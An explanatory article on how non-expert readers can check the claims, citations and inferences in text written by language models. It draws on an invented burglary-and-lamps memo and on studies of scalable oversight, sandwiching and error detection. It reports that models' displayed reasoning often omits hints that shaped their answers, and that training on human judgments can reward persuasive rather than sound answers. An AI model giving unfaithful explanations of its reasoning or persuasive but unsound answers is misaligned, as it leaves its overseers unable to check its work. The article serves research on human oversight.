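# How non-experts can check the reasoning in text written by language models

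## What can a reader check without knowing the subject?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a lot of analysis for people who do not know the subject. For example, a patient might ask what a scan result means, or a councillor might ask whether new street lamps would reduce crime. A non-expert reviewer is someone who judges an analysis without specialist knowledge of its subject. A specialist would compare the text with what she already knows, but a non-expert reviewer has only the text, the sources it cites and ordinary reasoning, which can expose some errors but not others.

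The following memo, invented as an illustration, contains errors of both sorts:

> Eastside had 120 burglaries in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Brighter lamps were fitted in January 2025. They use 40% less power. They therefore cut burglary by 35%, so the council should fit them across the town.

### The parts of an argument

The memo consists of claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. The two burglary counts are also evidence, meaning claims that rest on a source or observation the reader could look up, here the police figures. An inference is the step from one or more claims to a further claim. The memo contains two inferences. The first goes from the counts and the date of the new lamps to the conclusion that the lamps cut burglary by 35%. The second goes from that conclusion to the advice to fit them everywhere. The claims an inference starts from are its premises, and a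 writer can leave a premise unstated.

An argument can fail because a premise is false or because the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and these failures call for different checks. A fall from 120 burglaries to 90 is 25%, so the memo's figures do not support its claim of 35%, even though the figures themselves may be true. If the memo had given the 2025 count as 78, the 35% would be correct arithmetic, but the argument would still fail because the real count was 90. A reader would have to check the police figures to find that false premise. Neither kind of failure proves the conclusion false, and brighter lamps may well deter burglars even if this memo does not show it.

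Many models also print steps or an explanation along with their answer, but this displayed reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the displayed steps mentioned it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which summarises the experiments, the hint appeared only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites mixed evidence. Some work found that displayed steps reflected the model's process more faithfully when the model needed them to reach the answer, while other work found that models kept producing steps long after the answer had settled.

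Someone judging a single memo can check whether the stated premises support the conclusion, even though the written reasoning may not show how the model reached it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and construct the justification afterwards, and that such a justification is still useful if it lets someone else confirm the answer.

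### Three classes of error

A reader can find some errors from the text alone, some by checking a source she can open, and others only with knowledge of the field.

From the text alone, a reader can find contradictions, wrong sums and conclusions that go further than their premises support. The memo's 35% is a wrong sum, and even dividing the fall by the 2025 count gives 33%. Its second fault is irrelevant material, which makes the conclusion neither more nor less likely. The lamps' 40% power saving would belong in a memo on running costs, but it has no bearing on burglary. The third fault is crediting the lamps with the whole fall, which assumes, without saying so, that burglary would otherwise have stayed level. A reader who knows nothing about policing can at least notice this assumption by asking what would have happened without the lamps.

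The reader needs a source to answer that question. The memo leaves out the fact that burglary fell just as much in districts without new lamps. This is an omission, an error in which a text leaves out a premise or fact its conclusion needs. The reader can discover it if the council or the police publish figures by district and she thinks to look.

Readers more commonly check a citation by opening its source. Some references do not exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a study in *The Lancet*, by Topaz and colleagues, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers published under people's names. The share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. More often, the reference exists but does not support the claim. Three models tested for *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical questions, produced 4,649 citations to real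 items. One automated grader found that 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second grader put the last figure at 10.6%.

A link can open and still not support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but accuracy against those pages was their weakest point, and more searching made it worse. Two cases from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial reports written by such systems, show what a patient reader can catch. One report dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another gave the correct price for a corporate takeover but cited a page that, according to an internet archive, had never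 existed. A bad citation therefore leaves a claim unsupported but does not show that it is false.

Neither check can catch the memo's fourth fault. The police changed their rule for counting burglaries in January 2025, the month the lamps went up, so the two annual totals may not measure the same thing. Only a specialist would know this. A careful reader who opened the police figures would find 120 and 90, as in the memo, and would probably become more confident in it. False background assumptions and missing facts of this kind remain hard to catch with any procedure that non-experts use.

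Errors that take subject knowledge to find are also the least studied in experiments. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts marking the errors, because few such collections existed. They note that nearly all the comparable collections in one recent survey cover only inconsistency with the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own output. An attentive reader can find much of that without outside knowledge. User studies also tend to test errors that can be found this way. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave participants five error labels, including "missing reasoning step" and "irrelevant reasoning", but planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises. They defined a wrong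 premise as one that contradicts the problem or an earlier step, so a reader can find it by checking the text.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Developers of AI systems face a difficulty similar to the councillor's. They train models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and if the judges cannot tell a sound answer from a merely persuasive one, training will reward the persuasive one. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce or fully judge unaided. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a central problem for this research, which is that people most want help from AI where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, and that is where they are least able to confirm that the help is good.

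Studying what non-experts can check is awkward because the experimenter also needs to know who was right. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a method she called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique that doesn't involve the experts' help or anything the experts have already written. The experts then grade the result. If the non-experts do well, their technique might also work in future cases where no expert exists to grade the work.

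Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment on this pattern, in a relaxed form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it all.

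| Average accuracy in the 2022 experiment | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The result encouraged the field, but the model was a 2022 chat assistant, far less capable than current systems. Each group had five members, one of whom the researchers dropped for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer does. Even then, they sometimes accepted false statements because the model stated them confidently and they could not check them. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

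When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found a less flattering explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. We would expect this pattern if people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. On a general-knowledge test, this strategy scores higher than either the person or the model alone, without anybody evaluating an argument. Its advantage shrinks as models come to know everything their users know.

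Their own experiment removed most of that advantage. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar, each with two possible answers, and let them question GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right on exactly 75% of the questions. The participants scored 71%, less than if they had copied those initial answers. In 72 conversations, the participant got the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. People can spot contradictions without specialist knowledge, and doing so helped some participants here, but not enough to make up for the times people rejected a correct initial answer.

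*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to the requirements for a new website. Its system broke them into small multiple-choice decisions that a non-expert could make. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, it met 55% of the intended requirements with this system, compared with 36% after ordinary conversation. In the main tests, another model played the non-expert and a third did the grading, so the results are weak evidence of what people notice.

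Scoring judges only on their final answers also doesn't measure whether they found the actual mistake. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight research has paid far too little attention to this. A judge who rejects the lamp memo because 40% seems suspiciously round reaches the right verdict without finding the error, and will be no better at checking the next memo. Localisation, which requires the judge to name the step that contains the error, is a stricter test than a yes-or-no verdict.

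### Is checking easier than producing?

Most hopes for scalable oversight rest on the assumption that work is easier to check than to produce. The usual argument, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) restates, is that producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking means looking at one candidate. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Anyone who can check answers can in principle also produce one, by testing candidates until one passes, so the difference is how long the search takes. Whether a computer can always avoid that search is the open question of P versus NP, and most computer scientists believe that it cannot.

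Sudoku, though, belongs to a family of problems that mathematicians define by how quickly their solutions can be checked. Outside that family, checking can be harder than producing an answer. For example, writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Readers can partly avoid this difficulty by sending back work too tangled to follow and asking for something plainer, but only if they can tell when they have failed to follow it. This would not help with the lamp memo, which is not tangled. *Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges that where no exact test exists, the checker gives only an approximate judgment of quality. Using that judgment to choose among answers improves them on average but guarantees nothing about any particular answer.

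There are few direct measurements. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on nearly every problem, models were right more often when judging the steps of their own mathematical solutions than when producing them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a checker that approved every step without reading it would be right exactly as often as the steps were correct. The models did better than that, but the result doesn't show that checking was easy, and it concerns models rather than people.

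Fact-checking a text can cost far more than generating it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the price of generating a misinformation article with a model to the estimated price of fact-checking it with an automated agent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the article cost 1.4 cents and the check 17.9 cents, about thirteen times as much. For two cheaper models, the check cost over one hundred times as much as the article. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking. In mathematics, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls verification "the expensive step" because papers now appear faster than referees can read them.

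The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because checking can take less time than doing the work oneself and still take far longer than the model took to produce it. An individual reader can therefore gain by checking even when an institution can't keep up with the text it receives. Individuals don't always gain, though. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts responsible for overseeing an AI that graded student tests mostly regraded the tests by hand and compared marks, which used up the time the AI had saved. The effort required also varies a good deal within one document. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) separates checks that take a skim from checks that require working through the argument's internal logic, and observes that every new reader has to repeat that work, whereas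 an author has to lay out the structure only once.

### When an explanation helps

That observation suggests that a model could make its answers easier to check by explaining them. For years the results were disappointing because people who saw a model's explanation trusted the model more, whether or not it was right. Fok and Weld argue that this happens because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and most explanations do not.

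Their main example is a maze. A program reports that a route exists from entrance to exit. If it says only that, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Whether an explanation lets the reader check the answer matters much more than the form it takes. When a program is asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence is all the reader needs to check the answer. But when a program is asked whether a film review is favourable, it can highlight the enthusiastic opening lines of a review that ends in disappointment, which makes a wrong answer look justified.

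The lamp memo resembles a variant of the maze with three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest route. Drawing the route to the recommended exit barely helps, because the reader still knows nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the best route to each exit. The memo likewise gives figures only for Eastside, although its conclusion depends on a comparison with the districts that kept their old lamps. A reader who detects a bad explanation still has to answer the original question and has saved no time.

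Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They classify five as cases where the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the model together outperformed either alone. The explanation brought no clear benefit of this kind in the other 24. The team failed to outperform the better partner in 21 of those, and succeeded in three where the model's answer and confidence score had been enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the outcomes when they classified the studies, and one of the five successes is the 2022 sandwiching experiment, whose gain may have come partly from what participants already knew. They also acknowledge that answers to most real tasks can't be easily verified, whatever form the explanation takes. The person checking must at least know enough to recognise a correct solution.

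Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suspected that over-trust (accepting the model's answer when it is wrong) is more a choice than a fixed mental weakness, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its suggested path ran through a wall.

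Highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-trust on small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a reduction on the medium ones. It did reduce over-trust on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50 and hard to solve unaided. Spelling out the same path in words ("left, up, right") led to more over-trust than highlighting it, and in an exploratory comparison, the words were no better than no explanation. In another condition, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-trust fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

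On the large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Anyone who followed the line could see the error, so these results are evidence about whether people will make a check that they are able to make. Most of what language models display is prose, and the written directions are the closest thing to it in these experiments. Checking each step of a paragraph against the figures it came from is a similar chore, and readers may well decide that it is not worth the trouble.

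## How many errors do readers catch without help, and how is that measured?

To measure how many errors readers catch, a researcher needs texts whose errors she already knows. She can plant the errors herself. For example, she could take a sound version of the lamp memo, change its correct figure of 25% to 35%, and give the altered memo to some readers and the original to others. She would then compare how many readers in each group report an error. Because the two versions differ only in that figure, a clear difference between the groups must come from the planted error. Alternatively, she can collect analyses that models got wrong on their own and pay experts to mark the mistakes.

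### Planted and natural errors

Recchia and colleagues used both methods for *FindTheFlaws*. For the mathematics problems, they had GPT-4 insert errors into expert-written solutions, then checked and revised every result by hand. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still arrived at the right answer. For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and twenty specialists, most with doctorates, reworked them. The specialists were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

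The medical part contains natural errors. The researchers chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the official key. Two clinicians evaluated each of the model's answers, spending a median of about half an hour per question. The researchers set aside 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer.

Experts also disagree about single sentences. Two doctors read 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery. At least one of them found fault with 1,077, but both found fault with only 598. A study that scored lay readers against one doctor's marks would count some reasonable objections as mistakes and treat any error the doctor overlooked as sound text. Researchers who plant errors can be much surer of the right answer, but they learn less about the mistakes that models really make.

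### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag. A study has to report both, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, combines the two and misleads when most items are sound. If 10 of 100 memos contain an error, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them has 90% accuracy but catches no errors.

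These rates concern errors in the reasoning, whereas over-trust (accepting a wrong answer) and under-trust (rejecting a right one) concern the answer. Bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. A reader who misses the flaw and accepts that answer has failed to detect an error but has not over-trusted the model.

Localisation, the stricter test, is hard even for specialists. When Recchia and colleagues showed programmers flawed arguments about whether a piece of code worked, the programmers' explanations of the flaw matched the reference explanation 60% of the time. The figure was 26% for arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. A clinician judging flawed medical answers matched the reference in 34% of cases. A language model decided what counted as a match, and some of the mismatches may be legitimate differences of opinion.

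### Errors in moral reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of how well readers detect flaws in displayed reasoning. It used moral judgements about pictures because readers can't look up the right verdict and often have their own opinion. Each of the 400 scenarios paired an image with a short description, and an existing collection labelled the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with a verdict that contradicted it. Each of 800 American online workers saw one of the resulting 800 items.

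A model first wrote a sound chain of reasoning for each verdict, which another model and two people checked. The researchers left some chains unchanged and put one error in each of the others, choosing a sentence that was important to the argument. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to contradict an earlier step. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. In a sample of 120 altered chains, two annotators confirmed that 95.8% contained the intended error.

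Participants first answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Chain | Flagged, all readers | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, verdict contradicts label | Mean agreement | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
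| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but only four in ten omissions. They also agreed with the verdict almost as much when a step was missing as when the reasoning was sound. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it is missing, whereas contradictions and invented details are on the page.

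### How often a flag is right

Suppose readers with these rates review 100 chains, of which 10 contain an omission and 90 are sound. They would flag about 4 of the 10 (39.4%) and about 14 of the 90 (15.5%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with an omission | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound chains | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 18 flags (22%) are right. The readers judge 80 of the 100 chains correctly, fewer than the 90 they would get right by approving every chain unread. Of the 82 chains they don't flag, 6 (7%) still contain an omission, which is only slightly better than the 10% among all the chains. If half the chains had contained an omission, about 72% of the same readers' flags would have been right. The usefulness of a flag therefore depends heavily on how common errors are, which a reader usually doesn't know.

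Psychologists separate a reader's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones from her readiness to flag. Their standard measure of the ability is the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It rests on a simple model in which every chain arouses some degree of suspicion and the reader flags those that exceed her threshold. Suspicion varies from chain to chain along a bell curve, and the curve for flawed chains sits higher than the one for sound chains. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

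d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. The false-alarm rate of 15.5% becomes −1.015.

- **Omissions:** d′ = −0.269 − (−1.015) = 0.75
- **Contradictions:** d′ = 0.496 − (−1.015) = 1.51

A d′ of zero would mean that readers flagged flawed and sound chains equally often. If the model holds, a d′ of 0.75 means that a reader shown a sound chain beside one with an omission would pick the flawed one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a contradiction, she would pick the flawed one 86% of the time. Each participant judged only one chain, so these figures describe the group as a whole and give little information about how much readers differ.

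Readers with a d′ of 0.75 could catch 80% of omissions by lowering their threshold for flagging an error, but they would then also flag 54% of the sound chains. Telling people to be more suspicious only moves this threshold, and they need a better way of checking to raise d′.

### Agreement and tone

People who missed a planted error then rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 on average, close to the 4.21 for sound chains. People who caught one averaged 3.30. We can't tell from these averages whether people agreed less because they had noticed a flaw or looked for flaws because they already disagreed. However, the researchers had varied the verdict, and the table shows that a wrong verdict raised the share of flags on every kind of chain, including sound ones.

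That suggests that disagreement mostly lowers the threshold at which readers call a chain flawed. Readers who got an unwelcome verdict caught more of the flaws but were no better at telling flawed chains from sound ones. For omissions, d′, which measures that ability, was 1.25 when the verdict matched the label and 0.56 when it contradicted the label. The 1.25 is uncertain because it depends on the 4% false-alarm rate, which is probably based on about four people.

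Not all flags on sound chains should count as false alarms. If the verdict is wrong, something in the argument for it must be wrong too, even if the chain contains none of the three planted errors, so a participant who answered yes for that reason was reasoning well. The rate of one correct flag in five is therefore somewhat too low. If all 100 verdicts in the example matched the label, readers would flag about 3 of the 10 omissions, missing 7 instead of 6, and between 3 and 4 of the 90 sound chains. Nearly half of their flags would then be right.

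Park and colleagues also gave each chain a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" and "clearly". Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include sound chains as well as flawed ones, since the average hit rate across the three kinds of error is 58%. The confident wording may have made people less willing to flag anything, which would reduce false alarms as well as hits.

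In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people used only a model's explanation to estimate how likely its answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

### Models on the same task

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these models also did worst on omissions. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations. For a smaller set of chains, the researchers asked one model the same question five times. It caught every contradiction every time, but it caught 28% of the omissions on average and never more than half in a single attempt.

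The judging model's results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the model caught 31% of omissions and flagged 20% of sound chains. When also given definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79% and again flagged 20% of sound chains, which raises d′ from 0.35 to 1.65. When told to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains, and d′ fell to 1.28. The definitions made the model better at telling flawed chains from sound ones, while the narrower instruction mainly made it more likely to report errors, whether or not there were any. The human participants got only the general question, so the experiment doesn't show whether definitions would help people as much.

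To measure how often omissions occur, the researchers collected explanations from the six models for 200 scenarios and used GPT-5.2 as a judge to label the errors. They reported omissions in roughly 56–68% of the explanations, depending on the model. But in a smaller check described in an appendix, the judge found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations. The 56–68% may therefore be the share of errors that were omissions, rather than the share of explanations that contained one.

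Even 23% could be too high. The labels came from the same instructions that produced false flags on 20% of sound chains in the test above. A judge with those error rates would flag 23% of chains even if only about one in twenty were flawed. Two annotators agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample, which suggests that the judge was more accurate on real output than those error rates imply. Omissions seem to be the most frequent of the three errors, but these data don't show how often a reader will meet one.

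### Lay readers and medical advice

Studies of medical advice have similar results, though they measure different things. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. They had used an AI tool to write the replies, five of which contained wrong advice. With judgements pooled across replies, readers disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of judgements of wrong advice and 14% of judgements of correct advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. They agreed that wrong advice was accurate in 23% of judgements and were neutral in the rest.

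The average hides wide differences between complaints. About 77% of readers rejected the wrong advice about heartburn, but only 42% rejected the wrong advice about chest pain, where a mistake could be far more dangerous. The study used only one wrong reply per complaint, so the gap may be due to how a single reply was worded. Two other weaknesses are that no clinician checked which replies were accurate and that all readers may have seen the replies in the same order. Tone had little effect, unlike in the experiment on moral reasoning, but readers thought most of the replies sounded confident, including those meant to be tentative.

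*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used errors that a model had made itself rather than planted ones. Four physicians graded the model's answers to 150 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. Their grades put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group, which included answers that most of the graders had marked only as "maybe" accurate. On average, lay readers who didn't know the source found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as replies from the website's doctors. The readers didn't have to look for errors, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of them they would catch.

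Readers can miss errors even with the correct text in front of them. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave 563 online workers a hospital's discharge instructions beside a version by GPT-4o. In half of the conditions, the researchers had altered medical details at six places in the GPT-4o version. Participants could have found the changes by comparing the two texts, but their trust was on average only 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale in those conditions.

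The gap was smaller among people who said they habitually relied on AI. In the fitted equation, it disappears at less than half a point above average on the five-point reliance scale. The workers earned 50 cents each, so many may not have bothered to compare the texts. An earlier experiment with 338 students and three altered details also found that those who relied more on AI were less sensitive to errors. Both experiments measured only trust, and a person could have noticed a wrong dose and still given the system a middling score.

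### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors are best for comparing conditions. The experiment on moral reasoning varied tone at random, so the difference between hedged and confident chains of reasoning can't be due to the confident ones having worse arguments. A hit rate such as 39.4% is much harder to generalize to ordinary use.

How hard a planted error is to spot depends on who planted it. A rewritten sentence that flatly denies an earlier one is probably easier to spot than most contradictions in a model's own text, but experts wrote the science errors in *FindTheFlaws* to deceive readers. Real output may also contain several mixed or subtle flaws, while each altered chain was meant to contain exactly one. Hit rates for planted errors could therefore overstate or understate how many natural errors readers catch, and finding out which would require a comparable study of natural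 errors.

Omissions are a special case, because writers leave out steps all the time and readers supply them. The lamp memo doesn't explain that 90 is less than 120, and it doesn't need to. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have found a deleted step too obvious to mention. Those participants would count as having missed an error even though they had followed the argument. The lamp memo's missing figures for other districts are a different kind of omission, because they could overturn its conclusion. An experiment that separated the two kinds might find a higher hit rate for the omissions that matter, or a lower one because readers can't supply a fact they have never heard.

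Experiments also make readers expect errors, because asking someone whether a text contains one is a warning that most readers never get. The clinicians who annotated *FindTheFlaws* may have shown this effect. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model got only 20% of the questions right. The main annotator's agreement with the model fell from 69% on the earlier questions to 58% on the later ones. The warning may not be the cause, since the questions were different and the other clinicians did not change noticeably.

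### A glance or a review

A single yes-or-no question about one item may measure what readers notice at a glance rather than what they would find in a careful review. Park and colleagues accept this and describe their question as a test of the spontaneous attention people give to explanations they would normally skim. They make no claim about sentence-by-sentence checking. The median participant spent 6.8 minutes on the whole task, and hit rates stayed stable when the researchers excluded fast responses, so most participants evidently did more than glance. However, no one asked them to check the reasoning step by step.

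Readers also did not have to say where the error was. Since 15.5% of readers flagged chains with no planted error, some who flagged a chain with a missing step were presumably objecting to something else. If readers who missed the omission flagged the chain at that same 15.5% rate, only about 28% of readers noticed the missing step, and the remaining 11 percentage points of the hit rate came from other complaints. For contradictions, the same correction lowers the rate from 69% to 63%.

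The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* suggests that more time alone isn't enough to make people much better at catching errors. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 legal, surgical and Lojban questions. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, recorded their screens, and earned $17.50 per question. The model also gave half of them a list of points to research.

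The group without the list scored 74% and the group with it scored 73%, while copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated each detail they confirmed as support for the whole answer. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent the rise in confidence.

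Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers, and they averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two outscored all 106 people who had started from the model's answer. Ten people are too few to show that doing the research first is better, but the result gives some reason to try it.

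## Does it help to separate evidence from inference?

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident as they confirmed details, even when the answer was wrong. A reader can guard against this by checking the facts and the inferences separately, so that confirming a burglary count, for example, doesn't by itself convince her to buy lamps.

### Labelling the lamp memo

The procedure has five steps:

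1. Split the text into single claims. One sentence may contain several.
2. Label each claim as a sourced fact, a calculation, an assumption or a judgement. A sourced fact is a piece of evidence. An assumption is a premise the writer takes for granted, and a judgement is a conclusion the writer draws from other claims.
3. Write a source next to each fact. If there isn't one, relabel the fact as an assumption.
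4. Open each source and check that it supports the claim as worded. Redo each calculation.
5. Suppose that all the facts are true, and ask whether the judgements follow from them.

The lamp memo cites nothing, so its reader would have to find the sources herself or ask the model for them. If she does, and also writes down the assumption that burglary would otherwise have stayed level, she gets this table:

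| Claim | Label | What she checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside had 120 burglaries in 2024 | Sourced fact | Police figures | Correct |
| Eastside had 90 burglaries in 2025 | Sourced fact | Police figures | Correct |
| Brighter lamps went up in January 2025 | Sourced fact | Council records | Correct |
| The lamps use 40% less power | Sourced fact | Manufacturer's data sheet | Correct |
| Burglary fell by 35% | Calculation | The sum | Wrong, it fell by 25% |
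| Burglary would otherwise have stayed level | Assumption, unstated | Figures for other districts | Doubtful, it fell as much there |
| The lamps caused the fall | Judgement | The inference | Does not follow |
| The council should fit them across the town | Judgement | The inference | Does not follow |

The memo's sentence "They therefore cut burglary by 35%" takes up two rows because it contains both a calculation and a claim about causes. A reader who kept them together might correct the number to 25% and not check the causal claim. The power saving is true and has a source, but she can cross it out because neither judgement about burglary uses it. Once she writes down the assumption, she can see that she needs figures from districts that kept their old lamps, and looking for them reveals what the memo left out.

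The table won't help her discover that the counting rule changed, because nothing in it prompts her to ask what the police were counting. She could add the assumption that they counted burglaries the same way in both years, but only if it occurs to her that they might not have.

The procedure is also slow. Four sentences produced eight rows, and a ten-page report could produce several hundred. It is quicker to start from the conclusion and label only the claims it depends on.

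### A rule from intelligence analysis

US intelligence analysts work under a similar rule, which requires them to distinguish the information they started from, their assumptions and their judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces these standards to a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, to which Congress responded with a law on the quality of analysis.

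The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change the judgement. An analyst who followed these rules would have written that the fall in burglary counts in favour of the lamps only if burglary would otherwise have stayed level, and that a similar fall elsewhere would undermine the conclusion. The councillor would then know to check burglary figures for other areas.

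ODNI also has a scale for rating documents against the nine standards for analytic work, which include the rule about assumptions. Evaluators grade a document from poor to excellent on most of the standards. Two evaluators agree on the grades and a third checks them. The scale does not appear to be public, but Tim van Gelder, whose research group studied it, describes it and its problems in a blog post.

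Van Gelder's group found that individual graders using the scale agreed poorly with one another, but agreement reached a reasonable level when the researchers combined the grades of three people who had worked independently. Grades from the scale also broadly matched the group's own assessments of the same documents. Van Gelder considers this grounds for "cautious optimism" but notes that outsiders don't know how reliable the scale is when agencies apply it to real intelligence reports.

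Some people who used the scale said it encouraged box-ticking. Van Gelder gives the example of the rule about assumptions. To apply it properly, an evaluator has to work out what the analyst assumed, which can be difficult. A tired evaluator may instead give a good grade because the document labels some assumptions, whether or not they are the right ones. A reader could make the same mistake with a model's neatly labelled answer.

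Van Gelder also objects that if evaluators add up the grades, a document with terrible logic can still score well because the rest of it is done properly. He adds that confirming every good quality may take as much work as writing the document. He suggests that looking for specific faults could be much quicker when the aim is only to decide whether a document is good enough. Someone with ten minutes to check the lamp memo would probably do better to look for one bad step than to grade all its qualities.

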